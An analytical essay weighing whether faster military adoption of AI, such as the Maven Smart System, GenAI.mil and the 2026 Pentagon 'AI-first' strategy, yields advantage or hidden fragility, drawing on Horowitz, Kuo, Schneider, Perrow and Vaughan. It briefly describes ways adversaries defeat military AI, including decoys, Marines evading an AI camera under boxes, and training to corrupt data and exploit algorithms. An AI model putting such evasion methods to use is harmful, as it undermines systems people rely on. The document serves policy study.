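# Does Faster Military Adoption of AI Produce Advantage or Accumulated Fragility?

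## What it means for a military to adopt AI, gain from it or be weakened by it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human perception or judgement, such as recognising a tank in drone footage, steering a weapon or drafting a supply plan. American weapons have used simple forms, including automatic target recognition, for decades. Use has widened since 2017, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) founded Project Maven to bring AI to its fighting forces. By 2026 AI had helped pick targets or guide weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 had made rapid adoption official policy.

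People disagree about whether adopting AI faster makes a military stronger or weaker, partly because they use key terms loosely. An announcement that a force "has" an AI system may mean that it owns some licences, or that its units could no longer fight without the software.

### Inventing, buying, fielding and adopting

After a military invents or buys a technology, it fields it by giving it to operational units. Adoption is broader than buying or fielding because it means bringing the technology into regular use, along with the training, organisation and doctrine (the official teaching on how a force fights) that the technology needs. Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice within a military, or from one military to others.

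The aircraft carrier shows that a military can adopt a technology without gaining much from it. The political scientist Horowitz (2018) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly for launching planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had invested less in battleships, used it as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. Owning carriers was also not enough for the Soviet Union, which tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz calls the money and organisational ability that a military needs to make use of an innovation "adoption capacity".

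A force can also buy and field a system for years without really adopting it. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, draws on his service as an Army aviation officer to describe one such case. From 2014 the US Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with a drone called the Shadow. Units trained with the drones but began leaving them behind when they deployed to combat, because they had more reliable surveillance aircraft there. The Army kept the programme until 2025.

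Official figures on AI have the same gap, since they count users without showing whether anyone's work improved. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial chatbots. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported his estimate that about 500,000 of them use generative AI nearly every day. The second figure is closer to a measure of adoption, because the first also reflects access and curiosity. Official counts of users also differ. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an official total higher than Mazol's.

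### What militaries use AI for

The most important military use of AI in current wars is decision support, in which a system gives a human decision-maker information or recommendations, such as a list of proposed targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says these systems can help with nearly any task in which staff must interpret large volumes of mixed data and then act, not only targeting. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* notes that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support software, such as a program that ranks courses of action for a commander.

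In weapons with autonomous functions, the software steers the weapon itself. One example is terminal guidance on Ukrainian attack drones. A pilot flies the drone by video link and selects a target; if Russian jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards that target on its own. According to Steckler, one Ukrainian company supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, and all the unmanned systems in that war still need at least one human pilot. Most of these drones do not search for and choose their own targets.

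The military AI tools with the most users are for office work and planning. They are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and they draft documents, summarise them and answer questions about them. In August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model to its GenAI.mil portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the military version of ChatGPT would support unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. The same kind of model can also be used in a targeting system, where a mistake may do far more harm than one on a travel form.

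### The Maven Smart System and the path from sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining sensor data and for proposing and managing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google worked on until it withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, then became the main industrial partner and built the platform. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think-tank explainer, describes it as a single map-based display combining drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

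About 50,000 people used the Maven Smart System in January 2026, and more than 100,000 did by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October, the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it covers (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

Soldiers call the process from detecting a target to striking it the "kill chain". Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *What is the kill chain* breaks it into six steps, and Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* identifies the same six as the model for US joint targeting, which is targeting in operations that combine the military services.

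1. **Find.** Drones and satellites collect images. Image-recognition software scans them and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.
2. **Fix.** Staff establish the object's exact coordinates and its status: a working launcher, a wreck or a decoy. Maven helps by putting the different sensors' data on one map.
3. **Track.** Sensors follow the launcher if it moves.
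4. **Target.** Staff choose the means of attack. Maven can rank the available aircraft or other weapons, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. **Engage.** A unit attacks. The user can send the order from the same screen.
6. **Assess.** Staff study new images to see what the strike did and whether to repeat it.

AI has entered this chain mostly at the first and fourth steps. Language models came later and have a different role. Staff can question them in ordinary English, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections over time. But much of the time saved comes simply from integrating data. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

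The human checks come mainly before the engagement. US targeting doctrine requires three things before a commander approves a strike: positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage weighed against military necessity, and a legal review (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). How much of the remaining work a machine may do depends partly on its settings. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of Palantir's software can run in a mode where a person approves the target and the system then connects sensor to weapon.

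David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is less clear in practice than on paper. IAPS argues that a decision-support system has already narrowed the options by the time a human looks at them, and that people under time pressure may rely on its advice more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency known as automation bias.

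### Advantage depends on the opponent

Advantage is a gain in a force's ability to achieve its aims against a particular opponent. Greater speed or output may or may not lead to it. For example, faster targeting is an advantage if enemy launchers were escaping because targeting was slow, but not if the enemy can absorb the extra strikes and carry on.

A technology's military value also changes once the other side has it. In Horowitz's example, the machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. A lead lasts longer when rivals are slow to copy. Technologies with commercial uses tend to spread quickly, as railways did in the nineteenth century. Because AI is largely commercial, Horowitz thought early movers might not stay ahead for long. But he also thought they may keep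 their lead if the most useful military applications come from secret defence research or need computing power that few can afford.

Opponents also adapt by deceiving or disrupting a system instead of copying it. Russian and Ukrainian forces put out inflatable and plywood decoys, build fake bunkers and wear cloaks that mask body heat. In one test, US Marines got past a camera that used AI to detect people, some by moving under cardboard boxes and others by disguising themselves as trees. Steckler writes that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. A system's past performance against an enemy is therefore a poor guide to its value once that enemy has adapted.

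### Fragility and how it can accumulate

Fragility is weakness that stays hidden in ordinary use and appears when conditions change or an enemy interferes. For example, a radio-controlled drone without terminal guidance flies well until someone jams the link. The larger worry is that such weaknesses add up across a force while each new system, taken alone, looks like an improvement.

Weaknesses can accumulate through dependence. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, list what a force comes to rely on when it builds AI into its operations: valid data, robust models and resilient networks. An enemy who corrupts any of these can do damage without firing a shot. Annett and Giordano add that competition can make an institution less patient with deep evaluation, so it may take on new dependencies before anyone has examined the old ones.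 Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reported that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data, which is convenient but leaves fewer alternatives if Maven fails. The Pentagon encountered this kind of problem in early 2026, when it fell out with Anthropic, whose Claude was the language model inside Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on another model.

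Adopting AI can also cause skills to lapse. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. It used about 20 people, whereas the earlier cell had drawn on more than 2,000. But a corps that organises itself around 20 people cannot do the work by hand when the network goes down unless it maintains a fallback and practises using it. The same change can therefore give a force an advantage and make it more fragile.

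Success in easy conditions then hides the problem. An opponent with few jammers and decoys will not expose faults that a stronger one would, and the people who do notice faults may have little reason to speak up. Steckler's squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the Apache-Shadow pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing the end of the programme. Testing, backup systems and practice without the software all reduce fragility, but they take time and money, which is why the pace of adoption matters.

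### Systems that stay fixed and models that keep changing

Hidden faults are harder to find in some kinds of AI than in others. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, from generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. An image-recognition program that labels vehicles is narrow. Testers can show it thousands of pictures, count its errors, compare it with human analysts and learn where it does badly, such as in fog. The results hold as long as nobody alters the program and the conditions stay similar.

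A general language model may summarise a report well and then invent a fact in answer to the next question, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Its developer also replaces it every few months, and the new version may have lost old faults and gained different ones, so operators who had learned when to doubt the previous version have to learn again. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that this makes obsolete the traditional approach of testing a system once and deploying it for good. Yet current US policy calls for the military to deploy new frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, within 30 days of release. Maven now contains both image recognition and language models, so a test of its image recognition leaves its language models unexamined.

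### Why the answer is hard to find

A company that adopts the wrong technology soon finds out because it loses customers. The strategist Luttwak, in *Reinventing Military Innovation*, observes that armed forces in peacetime have no market to correct them and no objective way to match technical possibilities to strategic priorities. Major wars would correct them, but such wars are rare, and each is fought between particular opponents in particular conditions.

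When a war does come, much of the evidence stays secret. Sullivan (2026) adds in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that commanders often cannot find out what was at the place they struck, and that institutions reward accounts of success. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its object identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

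Speed, by contrast, is easy to measure. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure measures output, and Steckler compares such totals with the hundreds of thousands of sorties the United States flew over Vietnam, which were a notoriously bad guide to who was winning.

With so little direct evidence, people fall back on general views of how militaries change, three of which are prominent. The first is that a force that puts AI to use sooner will outpace its rivals, and that falling behind is more dangerous than fielding imperfect systems. The second is that a force that fields systems faster than it can test and understand them accumulates weaknesses that a capable enemy will eventually expose. The third is that training, organisation and the ability to learn from mistakes determine whether a military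 gains from AI, whether it adopts early or late.

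## The case that speed wins

The view that a military gains by adopting AI sooner than its rivals became official American policy on 9 January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), signed a six-page memorandum ordering it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), treats military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

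Advocates of faster adoption argue that rivals are adopting AI too, so a force that doesn't will fall behind. They add that AI models go out of date within months, so a force that takes years to approve one always works with old technology. In their view, militaries learn what a system is good for mainly by using it, and what they learn early helps them learn more later, so a lead grows. Advocates therefore conclude that delay does more harm than error.

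### What the policy orders

Hegseth built the policy around seven "pace-setting projects". Each has a single accountable leader and reports progress monthly, and each had six months to give users a first demonstration.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to executing strikes |
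| Ender's Foundry | AI improves the simulation of combat |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Deterrence becomes more active and its results easier to read |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models reach all three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

The Pentagon's AI office must measure how quickly these projects deploy their systems. It must also get new commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that schedule is a main criterion for buying from it. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of barriers includes contracting and hiring rules and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. It also includes test and evaluation, which examines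 what a system does, under which conditions, and how it fails, both before and after fielding. The board can therefore waive some of the checks that would reveal faults.

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces a Biden-era memorandum, calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. That is a fair account of the emphasis, but Trump's memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods of testing them. It therefore requires the test and evaluation that the January document treated as a possible barrier.

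### Rivals are adopting AI too

The most detailed public evidence on China's pace comes from its military's purchasing documents. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted decision-support software, tools for detecting ships and submarines, deepfake generators and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. Many requests had small budgets and gave the contractor only three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experimentation and prototyping.

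Those deadlines show how fast the PLA orders software, but Probasco and colleagues could not establish how much of it worked or reached units. The PLA also hinders itself by excluding companies less than three years old from many of the requests. In a separate study of contracts from the same two years, CSET found that 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned enterprises or defence research institutes, the traditional suppliers. CSET also reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found many defence scholars worried that the PLA was behind the United States in fielding AI. China is clearly trying out many uses of AI quickly, but outsiders cannot tell how quickly it is adopting them.

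Whether this is a race depends on the definition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses Michael Wallace's, which requires abnormal growth in military spending by two or more rivals. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year, and growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent. Military AI fell far short of that. An independent estimate for 2020 put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent. He thought the real contest was over which military's organisational culture could adopt the technology.

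The Pentagon has since asked for close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and computing infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That is six times the 2020 figure, although the two sums cover different things. The request also covers only one country's AI computing, whereas Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth in total military spending on both sides.

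Supporters of speed can concede the point about spending, because their argument depends only on whether it matters who adopts AI first. Scharre himself expects early adopters to gain significant national advantages, though he thinks the larger ones will come from civilian uses. He describes the situation as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. He worries that leaders who believe they are in a race may cut testing short, and that rivals who hear them talk of one may do the same.

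### AI goes out of date in months

Few people dispute that AI models age quickly. A military that spends two years approving a model receives one that most civilians have stopped using. Hegseth's 30-day rule is meant to prevent this, but the Pentagon has sometimes moved much more slowly. About two months after GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, MeriTalk reported the Pentagon's deal to put ChatGPT on the portal. Staff got access only at the end of August, roughly half a year later (Fortune, 2026).

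Even a military that kept to the rule would not gain a lead, because the 30 days begin when the model is already on public sale. The stated aim of Trump's memorandum is to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use, which would remove a handicap. Rivals also have substitutes. The PLA has asked contractors to install models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and has sought advanced chips from the American firms Nvidia and AMD.

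Supporters reply that the American edge comes from assets a rival cannot download. Hegseth lists computing power, capital markets, entrepreneurs and two decades of operational data that no other military can replicate. Computing power is probably the most secure of these, provided that export controls keep the best chips from China, and Probasco and colleagues warn that relaxing the controls would help the PLA. The data may be worth less than Hegseth suggests, because much of it comes from campaigns against insurgents who had no navy and little ability to jam signals.

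### Militaries learn by using

Supporters cite the war in Ukraine as their main evidence for learning through use. RealClearWorld's *Speed Not Scale Will Decide the Next War* (2026) describes it as a contest of adaptation, in which each side deploys a weapon, watches the enemy counter it, changes it and sends it back. Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, write that drone designers in Ukraine work in cycles of a month or less, and that a breakthrough may work only once before the enemy copies or counters it. A test range cannot fully reproduce an enemy who adapts like this, which is a good reason to field early versions and improve them.

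The US Navy centred the AI strategy it announced in July 2026 on this idea. DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) quotes the acting secretary's foreword, which says that naval forces had defeated hundreds of drones and missiles from Iran and its proxies that year. Cao and his staff expect that in a long war "the force that learns and adapts faster will dominate its enemy", a line that appears in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*.

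The Navy's main measure is Mean Time to Effect, which The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes as the time from the capture of new data to a concrete military response or adaptation. Suppose enemy drones start to approach ships along a new kind of path. A ship's radar records the path, and the crew sends the recording to a processing centre. Software there marks how secret it is so that the right engineers can open it. The engineers retrain the program that detects drones, and the fleet tests and installs the update. Mean Time to Effect covers all five stages, and MeriTalk notes that the Navy can use the cycle to find the stage that delays the rest.

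Responding faster helps only if the update arrives before the enemy changes tactics again. If the enemy changes tactics every 30 days, a fleet that needs 40 days to respond is always too late. A fleet that responds in 20 days has a current answer a third of the time, and one that responds in 10 days has it two-thirds of the time. Beyond that there is less to gain, and going from two days to one adds only about three percentage points. Protection also depends on whether the updates work. A fleet that responds in 10 days with updates that succeed 90 per cent of the time is protected 60 per cent of the time. A fleet that responds in two days with updates that succeed half the time is protected 47 per cent of the time, even though its Mean Time to Effect is a fifth as long.

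Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that the strategy directs staff to connect everything to an outcome instead of looking only at activity, and that the Navy compares the cost and time of new tools with those of the old process. Hegseth likewise wants the AI office to measure "mission impact" as well as speed and usage, and he intends to base future funding mainly on usage and impact. Measuring outcomes could correct for hasty work. But deployments and users are far easier to count than effects in combat, so those counts are likely to dominate.

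Traffic on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, rules out the claim that 1.5 million people use it daily. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June 2026 that the department had gone from 80,000 AI users in December to 1.5 million who used it "every day", and The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* repeated the daily figure. But CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts by late May, or about 44 prompts per user over roughly five months. If 1.5 million people each typed one prompt a day, they would pass 57 million in 38 days. Later in June, the Department of War wrote only that 1.6 million people "have used" the portal.

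The growth is still remarkable, and it supports the idea that people find uses for a tool once they have it. Michael gave the example of an annual report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, which the software can help draft in five. He acknowledged that he meant average employees and not "the warfighters in Central Command". About 50,000 people had signed up for training, roughly one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list.

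### Early learning compounds

The scholarly case for moving first comes from Andrew Krepinevich, a former soldier who spent years in the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank. His book *The Origins of Victory* (2023) examines Britain's fast battleships before the First World War, Germany's combination of tanks and aircraft, American carrier warfare in the Pacific, and precision weapons. Krepinevich concludes that a military that "first masters the new form of warfare" gains a clear and potentially decisive advantage. The Washington Free Beacon's *In a War Against China, America Could Be the Underdog* quotes his warning that there is no reward for coming second.

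Krepinevich uses "mastery" to mean mastering a new way of fighting, which takes far longer than acquiring equipment. Todd (2024), in *Guest Book Review*, reports that the successful innovators in the book had a guiding vision of the problem to be solved and leaders who stayed unusually long, such as Admiral Moffett, who ran the US Navy's aviation bureau for twelve years. They also changed what they measured. The US Air Force, for example, stopped counting the aircraft in a strike and began counting the weapons it could deliver on target. These practices are unlike setting a 30-day deadline. Krepinevich also finds that the American armed forces show "few, if any" of the characteristics of successful innovators (quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy, *Book Shelf 24-17 ~ A disruptive path to victory*, 2024). The book supports Hegseth's goal of getting there first more than it supports his method.

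The historian Overy (2024) objects in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* that leads are temporary because rivals catch up. By the end of the Second World War, the Allies had copied Germany's methods and had far more tanks and aircraft. China and Russia have since closed much of the gap with the United States in precision weapons. The United States kept that lead for more than a decade, but both rivals had severe economic problems at the time.

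Krepinevich's own material includes a case for going second. Admiral Fisher, who led Britain's naval reforms, advised waiting until a rival had committed to a design and then building a much better ship. Supporters of speed can fairly reply that Fisher could wait only because British yards built so quickly. His example favours a force that can respond fast over one that merely starts early.

The evidence from Ukraine also fits poorly with the idea that learning compounds. If a breakthrough works only once, last month's lesson may be worthless by next month. The ability to learn can still build up, through working data links, engineers who know the equipment, and commanders used to changing their methods. The Navy aims to double its number of qualified data and AI engineers by the end of fiscal 2029, an investment in learning speed that takes about three years.

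### Delay costs more than error

Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and the Navy's strategy adopts the same judgement. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. A planning program that shortens strike times by skipping the estimate of civilian harm is misaligned, because it efficiently pursues the wrong goal. An image-recognition program that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in fog has the right goal but fails to achieve it.

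Hegseth never defines the term, and elsewhere in his memorandum "aligned" just means consistent with policy. The nearest equivalent in Trump's memorandum, which uses more exact terms, is "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Trump's memorandum distinguishes this from controllability (people can monitor and correct the system), reliability (the system performs as required in given conditions) and robustness (it keeps performing when conditions change). Hegseth probably meant loosely that systems do not yet behave quite as their users would like, which covers all four. If so, he is accepting a wide range of faults without estimating how likely or serious they are.

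His judgement is easy to defend for office work. If a chatbot writes a poor job description, someone rewrites it, and a year without the chatbot would have been worse. Michael likened the risks of GenAI.mil to those of a web browser. That comparison fails for Agent Network, whose software is meant to help with strikes, because nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. A sensible rule would tolerate more error where people can catch and reverse it, but Hegseth states one rule for the whole department.

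Supporters of faster adoption reply that caution also harms people. While a ship waits a year for better detection software, it has to face current missiles with an older program. A slow approval process also delays repairs, so known faults stay in service. Trump's memorandum adds that earlier administrations, despite their bureaucracy, left the military dangerously dependent on single vendors. Hegseth's remedy is to require systems whose components the Pentagon can replace with another company's, so that it can reverse a bad choice.

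Hegseth also expects failure to speed up learning. It can when people notice the failure, such as a drone crashing or a chatbot citing a regulation that a clerk knows does not exist. Frequent updates will not fix a fault that nobody has noticed, such as a targeting program's weakness against a decoy that the enemy is saving for a war.

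## The case that fast fielding builds up hidden weakness

Critics of rapid fielding argue that it leaves a force with more unnoticed faults. They also fear that it removes the older equipment, skills and spare time that would help the force cope when those faults appear. Their case draws on research into military reforms, computer networks and industrial accidents, much of it older than today's AI. Few of the researchers oppose innovation itself, and one of the main theories predicts harm only under a narrow condition.

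### Stripping the old to pay for the new

The political scientist Kendrick Kuo explains in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, how an innovation can weaken a force. A major innovation creates a new way of fighting, but it also tends to destroy part of an old one. Sometimes it destroys more than it creates, which Kuo calls self-defeating innovation. This happens in five steps, shown here with an imaginary army.

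1. A service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. The army must guard a longer border with fewer soldiers.
2. Senior officers gamble on a radically new capability. They bet on AI-guided drones.
3. They strip older capabilities to pay for it. The army disbands half its artillery.
4. The force over-specialises in something that cannot do the whole job alone. Few people notice, because nobody jams the drones very hard in exercises.
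5. War exposes the gap, and units have to recover the older methods. Fog and jamming ground the drones, and the army rebuilds its artillery under fire.

Kuo expects innovation to weaken a service when its commitments grow while its budget shrinks. He does not claim that innovation usually weakens armies, and he makes no prediction about a service whose commitments grow while its budget holds steady. Haste matters in his account because officers who believe their service is in crisis interpret thin evidence generously and cut short the arguments with sceptical colleagues that would normally expose a bad idea. He tested the theory on cases from 1919 to 1965, including British and German tank forces.

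The United States probably does not meet Kuo's condition today. The war with Iran added to the demands on its forces, but the Pentagon is asking for more money for AI, and replacing several older data systems with Maven gives up far less than disbanding artillery would. The closest evidence of over-specialisation comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Harper reported in September 2026 that Stanley had acknowledged the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting the supply chains it would need for a fight of 90 or 180 days. But he was describing an old weakness that AI had not yet fixed, not a capability the Pentagon had given up to pay for AI.

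Militaries also have a strong reason to refuse unreliable weapons, since their own people can die when the weapons fail. In War on the Rocks' *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald observe that organisations exist partly to reduce uncertainty, so they tend to resist changes that add to it. The Army units that left their Shadow drones behind on deployment showed the same reluctance.

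The US Navy's rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives, is a larger example. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, officials and contractors called it revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after 15 years and about $500 million. The barrels wore out quickly, the gun fired slowly, and ships could not supply enough power. The article treats this as American over-optimism and blames it partly on programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. The Navy found the faults before it came to depend on the gun, but it had 15 years to do so, and a worn barrel is easy to see. A targeting model's weakness against one kind of decoy is much harder to see, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule leaves little time to look for it.

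### Depending on the network

Even a well-funded force can become fragile. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming research at the Hoover Institution, describes a "capability/vulnerability paradox" in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the think tank CNAS. She argues that digital systems make a force more effective but, as it comes to rely on them, give it more to lose when they fail. She distinguishes a digitally enabled force, which uses networks but can fight without them, from a digitally dependent one, which has kept no other way of working.

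Schneider gives the example of the radar that guides the SA-3 anti-aircraft missile. With the old analogue radar, the missile's advertised chance of destroying its target is 0.5. A digital upgrade raises that to between 0.72 and 0.99, and the crew needs less training. But the upgraded radar connects to a network, which gives an enemy a way in. Operators who have only used its simple display may also be unable to spot false data and override it by hand.

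These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the digital radar can fail before the upgraded missile does worse on average than the old one. Suppose an enemy can disable the radar in some engagements and the crew has no fallback. If the upgraded missile's chance of success is 0.72 when the radar works, the threshold is 31 per cent of engagements. If the chance is 0.99, the threshold is 49 per cent. The upgrade is therefore a good purchase against most opponents. But a capable enemy would save its attacks on the radars for the night of its main air raid and try to disable them all at once. A crew that could still aim by hand as well as before would have a 0.5 chance with each missile that night, while a crew that had lost the skill would have almost none.

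Schneider's paradox therefore supports keeping a fallback more than it supports refusing the upgrade, although she thought current technology could not combine the highest capability with low vulnerability. In a later article, *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*, she adds that the danger depends not only on how dependent the force is but also on how easily adversaries can exploit the weakness. She also argues that this dependence can tempt both sides to strike first.

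In August 2025, the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, went down worldwide. NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX* reported that the outage left two dozen boats bobbing in the water and stopped operations for almost an hour. Marine Link (2026), which carried the same Reuters investigation, noted that Starlink had disrupted several of the Navy's tests. Tests are meant to find such weaknesses, and this outage was harmless, but the Navy could have lost the boats if it had happened in battle.

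Putting many functions on one system also gives an intruder more targets. The US Air Force combined applications for command, logistics and personnel data in a system called Cloud One, which runs on four companies' cloud services. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (December 2026) reported on the aftermath of a break-in there. Using four suppliers protects the Air Force if one of them has an outage, but it may not help against someone who gets into the system they all support.

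*Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (Tucker, 2026) describes the US Marine Corps' interest in software that links devices directly when the cloud goes down. Such software would keep AI available in more places, but it would not preserve the ability to plan a strike without AI, which a digitally enabled force in Schneider's sense would still have.

### Accidents without a broken part

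A system can fail without enemy action or a faulty component. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such failures normal accidents and traced them to complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee, and tightly coupled when each step follows the last so quickly that nobody has time to intervene.

Both could occur in a kill chain. Suppose an old database still lists a building as a barracks two years after it became a clinic. Image-recognition software correctly finds trucks outside, and a ranking program puts the building near the top of the list because an aircraft happens to be close. An analyst with one minute to decide sees three sources that seem to agree and approves the strike. The strike hits a clinic even though every component worked as its designers intended.

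Faster adoption can make such accidents more likely. It connects systems before people have learned how those systems interact, which adds complexity, and it removes the waiting time between steps, which tightens the coupling. Some of the delays that advocates of speed want to remove are wasteful, but others give people their only chance to notice a mistake.

Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, which seriously limits its use as a guide to policy. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) summarises him as concluding that catastrophe is "a structural inevitability" in systems of this kind, but an inevitable accident may come every year or once in a thousand years. A commander could therefore accept everything Perrow wrote and still reasonably decide that faster targeting was worth the risk.

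### How warnings come to look normal

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, explained why organisations miss warnings that seem obvious afterwards by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. The shuttle came home safely each time, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. Then a seal failed on an unusually cold morning and seven people died. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process in which people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and they come to see the breach as normal.

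The safety researcher Sidney Dekker added that competitive pressure encourages this drift, because each small step towards the limit makes the next one easier to justify. For example, a targeting staff's rules might require two independent sources for each target. If the staff accept one source in a busy week and nothing appears to go wrong, one source could be the usual practice a month later.

The drift may be harder to stop in targeting than it was at NASA. NASA's engineers recovered the boosters after each flight and could measure the damage to the seals, but commanders often get no such evidence from a strike. A staff may therefore count a strike on the wrong building as a success and as proof that one source is enough.

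American policy has created some of the conditions for drift. Kane and Chaudhry point out that Trump's memorandum of June 2026 names no office to ensure that AI is reliable and directs no money to the work. On 1 May the Pentagon had also increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and facilities for evaluating their models. As a result, fewer people can notice if others are cutting corners, though none of this proves that anyone is.

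### Organisations that run dangerous technology safely

The best reply to Perrow and Vaughan is that some organisations have run complex, dangerous technology for decades with very few disasters. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) cites studies of the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres as other examples.

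Staff in these organisations worry about failure even when things are going well, distrust simple explanations, learn from mistakes and let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide, regardless of rank. They plan for recovery as well as prevention. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) stresses the part human operators play in this, because people can adapt to events the designers never considered.

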